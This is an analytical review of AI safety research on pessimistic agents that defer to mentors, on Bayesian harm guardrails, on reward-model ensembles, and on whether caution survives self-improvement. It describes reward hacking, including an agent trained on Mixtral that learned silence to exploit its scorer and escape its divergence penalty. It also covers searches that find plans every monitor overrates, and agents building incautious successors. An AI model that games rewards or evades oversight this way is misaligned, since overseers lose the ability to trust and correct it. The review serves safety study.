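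The proof relies on the fact that, in Bayesian learning, each model either comes to predict the agent's observations correctly or loses its weight. The worst-case estimate among the top models therefore approaches the truth for any policy the agent sees often enough. If the mentor's policy kept looking much better than the agent's own, the agent would keep deferring and so keep learning what that policy earns. Its worst-case estimate for copying the mentor would rise until it preferred to do so, which contradicts the assumption that the agent was doing worse.

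The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and an action that gives a reward of 1/2. The agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

These results apply only in the long run and don't specify how long that takes. They also compare the agent's policy with the mentor's from the agent's current situation, as Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. So an agent that has ruined its prospects still counts as matching the mentor if the mentor could do no better from there.

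Plaut and colleagues give a stronger guarantee for a different agent that also asks for help. They compare its total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, and show that the average shortfall per step and the rate of asking both fall to zero. Their agent must be able to apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. Learning can be slow if situations vary along many dimensions. With ten dimensions, the bound on the total shortfall grows as the number of steps to the power 21/22, so halving the bound on the average shortfall would take about four million times as many steps.

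### Avoiding unprecedented events

Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem concerns any event *E* that has never happened before. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause *E*, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true world-model μ. The constant $c_E$ comes from an imaginary world, $\mu_E$, that behaves exactly like the true one until *E* happens and then gives no reward ever again. It is the prior weight of $\mu_E$ divided by that of μ.

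The proof has three steps:

1. Until *E* happens, both models make identical predictions, so no evidence can change the ratio of their weights.
2. The true model can lose weight through bad luck, but the probability that it ever falls to 1/*k* of its prior weight is at most 1/*k*.
3. As long as $\mu_E$ has a weight greater than 1 − β, the agent must include it among its top models. Any action that causes *E* then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will choose an action with a higher worst-case value if there is one, and otherwise it will defer.

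The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. Suppose $w(\mu)$ is 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.001. The true model's weight has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 0.0001, at which point $\mu_E$ would have a weight of only 0.0000001. Keeping the failure probability down to 1% therefore requires 1 − β to be at most 0.0000001, so the agent has to consider models that cover 99.99999% of its probability.

A training period in which the mentor makes every decision would help, because the true model would gain weight. If $w(\mu)$ rose to 0.5, 1 − β could be 0.000005. But training can't improve $c_E$, since $\mu_E$ fits the same evidence equally well. If the prior halves with every extra bit in a model's program, a $c_E$ of 0.001 means that describing the event takes about 10 extra bits. An event that takes 100 extra bits would have a $c_E$ of about 10⁻³⁰.

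The designers don't have to write that description themselves, because the agent's list only has to include a model that can detect the event. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world-model that a program can run within certain time and memory limits. The theorem is attractive mainly because it covers disasters nobody has anticipated.

It also covers harmless events, so the agent will avoid being the first to do something good. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent could still outperform people, who often miss patterns that their evidence makes 99% likely to be real. That is plausible at 99%, but much less plausible at the level of pessimism the example requires.

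### A precise prior with a cautious rule

The pessimistic agent has precise credences. In the example, it gives the third model a probability of exactly 0.1, and it could calculate a single probability for any event by averaging over all its models. Its caution comes entirely from its decision rule, which uses the models' probabilities only to decide which models to include.

This makes its choices sensitive to tiny changes in belief. With β at 0.95, if the third model's weight falls from 0.051 to 0.049, the worst case for the new action jumps from 0 to 0.8. For an expected-value maximizer, the action's value would barely change.

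The agent is also closer to Omohundro's prediction than an agent with a credal set is, because it already has a single probability function. To become a precise maximizer, it would only have to stop taking the minimum.

### Bounding the probability of harm

A system can also use worst-case reasoning only to veto actions that another program proposes. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues develop such a guardrail in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). They compare it to a committee of equally wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member. If the committee instead acts on the highest probability of harm that any member gives, it can't underestimate the true probability.

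Real theories aren't equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues give two ways to leave out the least plausible ones. One applies when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guardrail uses the theory with the highest product of its own probability and the probability of harm it predicts. After enough data, that theory's predicted probability of harm is at least as high as the true one. Suppose three theories with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give an action a 1%, 1% and 90% chance of causing harm, respectively. The products are 0.006, 0.003 and 0.09, so the guardrail uses the third theory's estimate of 90%, compared with a weighted average of 9.9%.

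An agent's actions change what it observes, so its data usually aren't independent in this way. The second method keeps a theory if its weight is at least a share α of the combined weight of that theory and all more probable ones. In the example, these shares are 1, 1/3 and 0.1. If α is 0.2, the guardrail therefore ignores the third theory and estimates the risk at 1%, but if α is 0.05, it keeps that theory and estimates the risk at 90%. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never drops the true theory and so never underestimates the risk.

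With a prior weight of 0.01 and a 1% chance of failure, α has to be below 0.0001. This is much less strict than the pessimistic agent's 0.0000001, because the guardrail only has to keep the true theory, while the pessimistic agent also has to keep an imaginary variant of it. However, the guardrail needs some source of information about what counts as harm. If that information comes from records, the data can't distinguish a theory about harm from a theory about *recorded* harm until the records become inaccurate. A small α keeps both theories under consideration.

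Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a game with ten actions, where rewards depend on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones. If a reward is too high, the game explodes and the episode ends. Otherwise, an episode lasts up to 25 steps. Using 10,000 episodes at each of several risk limits, they compared both methods with a guardrail that uses the average risk across theories and one that is given the true risk, which would normally be unknown.

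| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| True risk | Almost no explosions at low risk limits, many at a limit of 10% per step |
| Average risk | No explosions at low limits, frequent ones at higher limits, and generally less reward than with the true risk |
| Second method, α near 0 | Few explosions but little reward, because it rejected almost every action |
| Second method, middling α | Similar to average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
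| Second method, α near 1 | Frequent explosions, because it rarely rejected anything |
| First method | About as cautious as the second method with α near 0 |

Even a guardrail given the true risk fails at a limit of 10%, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing an explosion. More importantly, searching for a worrying theory had no clear advantage over averaging. In this game, a precise Bayesian could get similar protection by setting a low risk limit. But the game was simple enough for a prior over only 1,024 possibilities to include the truth, so it didn't test the cases where averaging seems most dangerous.

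The later work on this project relies on a single distribution. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals and keeps competing theories in a Bayesian posterior, so that it doesn't become overconfident in one of them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the part that makes predictions. Its guardrail withholds an answer if the predicted log-odds of harm are too much higher with the answer than with silence. For example, if the predicted risk is 1% with silence and 5% with the answer, the log-odds differ by 1.65.

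The paper argues that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically hides harm, because training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. The guarantee is relative to what an ideal Bayesian would predict from the same data, so it doesn't protect against dangers the data don't reveal. The paper gives requirements and proofs but leaves parts of the algorithm to future work.

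### Caution from expected value

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes the direct successor to the pessimistic agent. This agent maximizes expected value instead of taking a minimum, and it believes that rewards could be as low as −*L*, even though the true rewards always lie between 0 and 1. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and much to lose.

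In the three-model example, suppose the third model predicts −*L* for the new action instead of 0. The expected value of that action is 0.78 − 0.1*L*, so the agent prefers the familiar action whenever *L* is above 2.8. A precise expected-value maximizer can therefore be as cautious as a pessimist if its prior includes bad enough outcomes.

The agent yields to a mentor whenever its best option has an expected value of −1 or less. If *L* is 20 and only the new action is available, that action is worth −1.22 and a mentor takes over. A mentor also takes over for a while at random times, which become rarer, so that the agent can learn from it. These handovers aren't part of the maximization, because the agent plans as if it would never yield.

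Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent is never the first to cause an event *E* if *L* is at least $2^{K(E)+C}$, where *K(E)* is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event and *C* is a constant. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's bound, this one holds with certainty and doesn't depend on the prior weight of the true world. They also show that the number of steps at which the agent is noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$, where *T* is the total number of steps.

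Here too, strengthening the safety guarantee weakens the performance guarantee. Ignoring the constant, an *L* of about 1,000 covers events that a 10-bit program can recognize, while a 100-bit program requires an *L* of about 10³⁰. The performance bound contains a term that grows with the square of *L*, and at an *L* of 1,000, that term alone makes the bound uninformative for the first 2 × 10²⁰ steps. The agent might do much better than the bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

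### Replacing the ideal Bayesian with a trained network

No computer can run the Golden Handcuffs agent exactly, and Cohen and Hutter's agent is practical only with very simple models. Researchers have therefore begun to study approximations.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, found a weakness in the common shortcut of training a language model to earn reward while penalizing its divergence, measured by relative entropy, from a base model that imitates people. A good Bayesian imitator can't be sure what people would do in an unprecedented situation, so it gives some probability to simple policies that people would never follow. If it gives one of these policies a probability of 1/1,000, an agent can follow that policy from then on for a total penalty of at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

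In an experiment with the language model Mixtral 8x7B as the base, the trained agent exploited the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. Cohen and colleagues suggest using a pessimistic imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but the ideal version takes too much computation to test.

A more practical kind of pessimism changes the reward model, the network that estimates how good an answer is. Ordinary reward models can overrate unfamiliar answers. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a language model trained against a pessimistic reward model did better without the relative-entropy penalty than with it. With an ordinary reward model, removing the penalty made the results much worse. This suggests training can make a network usefully pessimistic, but the theorems about mentors and unprecedented events don't carry over to such a network.

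Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, calculates how accurate a learned predictor must be to defer when the ideal one would. Suppose the two predictors never differ by more than *b* in the probability of any event, whatever policy the agent considers, and its planning loses at most ζ. Their decisions are certain to agree only if the ideal value is further from the threshold than

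$$(L+1)\,b+\zeta$$

With *L* at 1,000, *b* at 0.001 and perfect planning, this margin is about 1. A designer can avoid missed deferrals by raising the threshold from −1 to about 0, but the agent will then ask for help more often than necessary.

Small average errors in training don't ensure that *b* is small. A predictor's errors can be concentrated in situations that were rare in training, and deferral matters most in those situations. After an event with a training probability of 1/1,000, the error could be 1,000 times the average for a whole episode.

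Even if a learned agent defers exactly when the ideal agent does, it may not perform as well in every world. In Suwandi's example, two worlds are equally likely. The first action succeeds only in the first world, and the second action only in the second. The ideal agent is indifferent and happens to take the first action, but a tiny error leads the learned agent to take the second. Both are confident enough not to defer, yet in the first world the ideal agent always succeeds and the learned agent always fails.

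## Would that caution survive self-improvement?

The pessimistic agent could lose its caution by building a successor without it, or by learning until its models agree. A strong search could also find plans that every model overrates, and developers could replace the agent with a less cautious one. Only building the successor would be the agent's own decision, and Cohen and Hutter's theorem about unprecedented events seems to rule that out.

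### Would the agent build an incautious successor?

For an agent that has never built another agent, building an incautious successor would be an unprecedented event. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never be the first to cause such an event, because one of the models it takes seriously predicts zero reward forever afterwards. In a corollary called "Change is useless", Cohen and Hutter count an event as possibly useful if some policy could cause it and still have positive value at that point. An event that has never happened fails this test, with the same high probability as in the theorem. The agent then has no motive to build the successor, however much reward its other models predict.

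This would make the pessimistic agent an exception to Omohundro's prediction. To become a precise expected-utility maximizer, it would only have to stop taking the minimum over its models, but it assigns that edit a worst-case value of zero. It assigns the same value to its first bug fix and to building a copy of itself, so it isn't even reflectively consistent. It keeps its caution by not improving itself at all unless the mentor takes the first step.

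The theorem's protection against incautious successors depends on what counts as an event. An event is a set of histories, each containing everything the agent has done and observed, plus its next action. A program must be able to recognize the event from this record within the time and memory limits on the agent's world-models. For example, if those models may take total time proportional to the square of the number of steps, the check at step *t* may take time proportional to *t*, which is roughly enough to read the record once.

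"The agent runs a program it wrote" could meet this requirement. "The agent runs an incautious program" is harder to check, because no algorithm can predict what every program will do. The check could instead look for a visible sign, such as whether the code contains a call to the mentor, but a program could contain that call and never execute it.

Running an incautious program is one case of running a program of its own, so an agent that has never done the second won't do the first. This protection ends once the mentor runs a program for it. If rewards continue, the agent can rule out the model that predicted disaster, and the theorem then covers only narrower events, such as running a first program that never calls the mentor. These events take longer to describe and so require more pessimism. Ten more bits of description make the necessary 1 − β about 1,000 times smaller. Developers who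 use an agent to write software would probably end the broad protection on the first day by running one of its programs.

Small steps don't necessarily evade the theorem. Suppose the mentor has lowered β several times, by 0.001 each time, and the agent could continue the series. Lowering β from 0.900 to 0.899 is routine when described as another 0.001 reduction, but it can also be described, still briefly, as the first edit to take β below 0.9. A careful mentor would also help. By another of Cohen and Hutter's corollaries, a pessimistic enough agent probably never takes an action the mentor would never take, provided that a program within the same limits can identify those actions.

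The agent's set of world-models must also include the true one, which must describe the consequences of every action, including building the successor. This is a problem if the successor is as powerful as the agent. The agent compares all of its world-models, which generally takes more computation than running any one of them. A model of a world that contains a second such agent may therefore require too much computation to be in the set.

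The most basic limitation is that Cohen and Hutter place the agent outside its environment. A world-model receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, and a policy's value is calculated as if the same policy will choose every later action. No action can change the program that chooses. We could describe an edit to the agent's code as an event after which the old policy's choices have no effect and the new code acts instead. The theorem would then cover the first such edit, if the list of world-models includes a suitable one. It would not cover retraining by developers, which the agent doesn't choose, or anything after the first edit, since the pessimistic policy would no longer be in control.

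### When is fading disagreement a good sign?

Even if nobody changes its code, the agent will ask for help less and less as its top models converge on the truth about the future its own behaviour leads to. The models can still make different predictions about actions the agent never takes.

Suppose an agent has edited 500 files without losing any data. One model predicts a 1% chance of data loss with each edit, and another predicts no losses. The first model's weight relative to the second falls to 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of what it was. A third model predicts no losses until the agent edits its own code, and then disaster. It predicted the 500 edits as well as the second model did, so their relative weight hasn't changed. The results give the agent good reason to stop worrying about ordinary edits, because its models disagreed about them, but it can still be wary of editing itself.

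Models can also agree because none of them represents the danger. Bengio and colleagues note that an agent with no correct model can end up trusting the wrong model closest to the truth, as the agent that kept buying losing tickets did. The disagreement then disappears, just as it would if the agent had found the truth.

The ideal agent avoids most blind spots by considering an enormous list of models. A practical agent might have a handful of neural networks trained on similar data, which tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions with three wrong answers each, two models that both erred chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared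 more of their errors, even when different companies had built them on different architectures. So although better models make fewer mistakes, comparing them reveals a smaller share of those mistakes.

Deferring whenever models disagree still catches many more mistakes than a majority vote does. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so a system that deferred whenever any model dissented would have caught about nine in ten of the majority's mistakes. It would also have deferred whenever one weak model disagreed with a correct majority, which could be very often.

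Comparing the models with one another cannot reveal an error they all share. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* for panels of AI judges that score answers. Suppose three judges give a plan 8, 8 and 9 out of 10. The plan's true quality might be 8, or it might be 2, with every judge about 6 points too generous. The scores, and therefore the disagreement between them, are the same in both cases.

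Detecting an error shared by the whole panel requires outside evidence, such as the result of running the code that the judges are scoring. One additional judge isn't enough if it makes mistakes of its own, because random errors in its scores look just like an error shared by the panel. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside checks can tell the two apart if the checks' errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's.

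### Searching for plans that fool every model

In the tests of shared errors, nobody deliberately looked for questions that all the models would get wrong. An agent that compares thousands of plans unintentionally does something close to this. The plan with the best worst-case score may be good, or every model may overrate it, and a longer search finds more plans of both kinds.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) studied the problem using reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model as a substitute for human judgement and trained groups of five smaller ones to predict its preferences. In some experiments they mislabelled a quarter of the preferences to imitate disagreement between people. A language model then wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question, and the smaller reward models picked one.

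With a single small reward model, a longer search could lead to answers that the large model scored lower. Taking the lowest of the five scores, as Gamma-maximin would, prevented this decline. Compared with the average single model, the groups of five improved the final result by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Averaging the five scores was less reliable, and with noisy labels a long search still made the answers worse.

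Coste and colleagues also trained the language model to earn high scores, instead of only choosing among its answers. Taking the lowest score again reduced the problem, but eliminating it required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably worsened the results.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less encouraging conclusion using preferences from real people. To get more varied reward models, they trained five from scratch with different random seeds. Summaries chosen by a group of these models beat the original model's summaries 90% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. The rate was 87.3% for groups that shared the same initial training and 85.3% for single reward models. Using the lowest score in a group generally worked less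 well than combining the scores in other ways.

The more varied groups still shared some errors, and training a language model against them made those errors much more visible. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the preference data but about half of the language model's answers after training. In another task, summaries doubled in length. When the reward models judged factual accuracy, the language model learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which left less to get wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that groups of networks often estimate uncertainty well near the line between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from their training data. A search can move into regions where they all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

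Afrin and Shihab calculate how much protection a panel loses when its members share errors. If *J* judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores is only as good as averaging

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Four judges with a correlation of 0.55 are worth about 1.5 independent ones, which is roughly what Afrin and Shihab measured for real panels of four. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 1.8.

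They also bound how far a search can exploit the remaining error. If extreme errors are rare enough and the panel isn't biased overall, the winner among *K* candidates gets a score that is too high by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

on average, where *v* describes the spread of the panel's average error. If each of the four judges has errors with a standard deviation of 1, this limit is about 2.5 for 100 candidates and 3.5 for 10,000. More searching keeps raising the limit, though ever more slowly. The bound assumes that the errors don't become larger in the unfamiliar regions that the search reaches, which is what went wrong for Eisenstein and colleagues.

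In a test on school mathematics problems, five judges scored 32 answers per problem from a small language model. At least one answer was correct for about 37% of the problems. Ranking the answers by their lowest score selected a correct one for 10.8% of the problems, ranking them by average score did so for 10.0%, and using the best single judge did so for 7.5%. These differences were too small to be conclusive. Averaged over all possible panels, five judges beat one by 2.8 percentage points. Panels therefore seem to help, but ranking by lowest score had no clear advantage over averaging.

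The ideal pessimistic agent's caution has to survive an even stronger search, because the agent compares every possible policy. It survives because, for every sufficiently simple event that hasn't happened, the agent takes seriously a model that predicts disaster would follow. Five similarly trained networks are unlikely to include such models. Cohen and colleagues are therefore reluctant to recommend an ensemble where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that its members cover all the important possibilities.

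### Why staying close to an imitator may not help

Penalizing departures from a model that imitates people also restrains a search, but the penalty can fail in unprecedented situations. Cohen and colleagues prove that after a simple unprecedented event, the total penalty for switching to a nearly reward-maximizing policy has an upper limit. That limit depends on how many bits it takes to describe the event, the agent's goal and one further number, but not on how long the agent follows the new policy. More training data helps only because the simplest events occur and are no longer unprecedented. As the data grows, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred increases more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

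The proof uses the same device as the theorem about unprecedented events. For every model of how people act, the imitator also considers a variant that matches it until the event and pursues reward afterwards, so earlier examples fit both equally well. Considering hidden variants of the world makes the pessimistic agent more careful, because it guards against the worst case. But an agent that only has to stay close to an *average* over models of human behaviour gains freedom to pursue reward, because the average gives the reward-seeking variant some probability. Building a first successor is the kind of simple, new event after which the penalty might stop working.

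In Cohen and colleagues' experiment with Mixtral 8x7B, the agent played a teacher and earned more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They limited the agent's total departure from the imitator over the conversation to 10 or 20 units of relative entropy. With 20 units, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program gave an empty reply half marks. With 10 units, the agent did the same less consistently. Ten units are enough for the agent to adopt a policy to which the imitator gives a probability of one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence.

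Another language model judged the original Mixtral's conversations better than the trained agent's 85% of the time with the smaller limit and 89% with the larger one. Lengthening the conversations without raising the limit didn't make the silences rarer. The agent incurred most of the penalty when it first switched to silence and could then stay silent with almost no further penalty.

Cohen and colleagues propose a remedy that again relies on the worst case. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda, describes an imitator that assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible model of the mentor. If three models assign an action probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0, the imitator assigns it 0. The imitator's probabilities for all actions may therefore add up to only 0.7, in which case it asks for help the other 30% of the time. As long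 as the true model of the mentor remains plausible, staying close to this imitator is at least as strict as staying close to the mentor.

This agent also asks for help less often as it learns. The cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum over an unlimited lifetime, so the probabilities must fall towards zero.

### What do developers select for?

An agent that waits for its mentor to take the first step in self-improvement leaves much of the choice of its successor to people. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes, by contrast, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change increased expected utility. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so developers test changes instead.

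Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. It starts with one coding agent, which uses a fixed language model and can edit its own Python code. In each round, the system picks an existing agent, which studies its own test results, proposes an improvement and produces a modified version of itself. The system is more likely to pick agents that score higher and have produced fewer modified versions. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On a second benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

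The first agent had tools for running commands and editing files but none for asking a person. Deferring also earns nothing when the score counts only solved tasks. Suppose a bold agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 50 and fails the other 50. A cautious version defers on 30 of them, including 10 that it would have solved, so it solves 40 and fails 30. A system that chose parents strictly in proportion to their scores would give the bold agent 25% more offspring. If each success added a point and each failure subtracted one, the bold agent would score 0 and the cautious one 10.

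The Darwin Gödel Machine also discards any new agent that can no longer edit code. An agent that refused to edit code out of caution would presumably be discarded too, and so leave no descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search by the productivity of whole lineages. This could penalize reluctance to self-modify even more directly. Zhang and colleagues fixed the rules for choosing parents in their system, but some later systems let agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

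Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmarks leave out safety, self-improvement could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next. They found no harmful behaviour in their own agents, which ran in isolated environments with time limits. They suggest adding safety to the criteria, so that the same process would favour safer agents.

Benchmarks of this kind select for bold actions, which don't require precise beliefs. An agent could keep several models that disagree and act on their average whenever deferring would lower its score. Its code would still contain the disagreeing models, and a developer could make it cautious again by changing one rule. But an agent that kept only one model would use less computation and score just as well, unless the other models improved its answers.

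Developers are also producing successors faster. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

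METR measured progress, so its assessment doesn't show whether newer models are less cautious. But faster development leaves people less time to examine each successor, and asking for help is least likely to earn credit on well-defined tasks. As AI systems do more of the research, how they make decisions may also affect what developers build next, through many small technical choices. The theorem about unprecedented events offers little protection here, because using AI to build AI is no longer unprecedented.

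Safety requirements, by contrast, favor caution. If a developer won't release a system that fails more than 35 of the 100 tasks, it has to hold back the bold agent in the example, however many tasks that agent solves, but can release the cautious one. A rule like this makes deferring worthwhile for any system that would otherwise exceed the limit, and the delays discourage developers from ignoring it. But it selects for caution only in situations that the tests contain, much as evolution corrects only the mistakes that animals get the chance to make.

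Requirements also have to take effect in time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July 2026 models were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. AP (2026) reported METR's finding about the pace of development and noted that some people were calling for a slowdown. A slowdown would give developers more time to test whether a successor still asks for help when it should.
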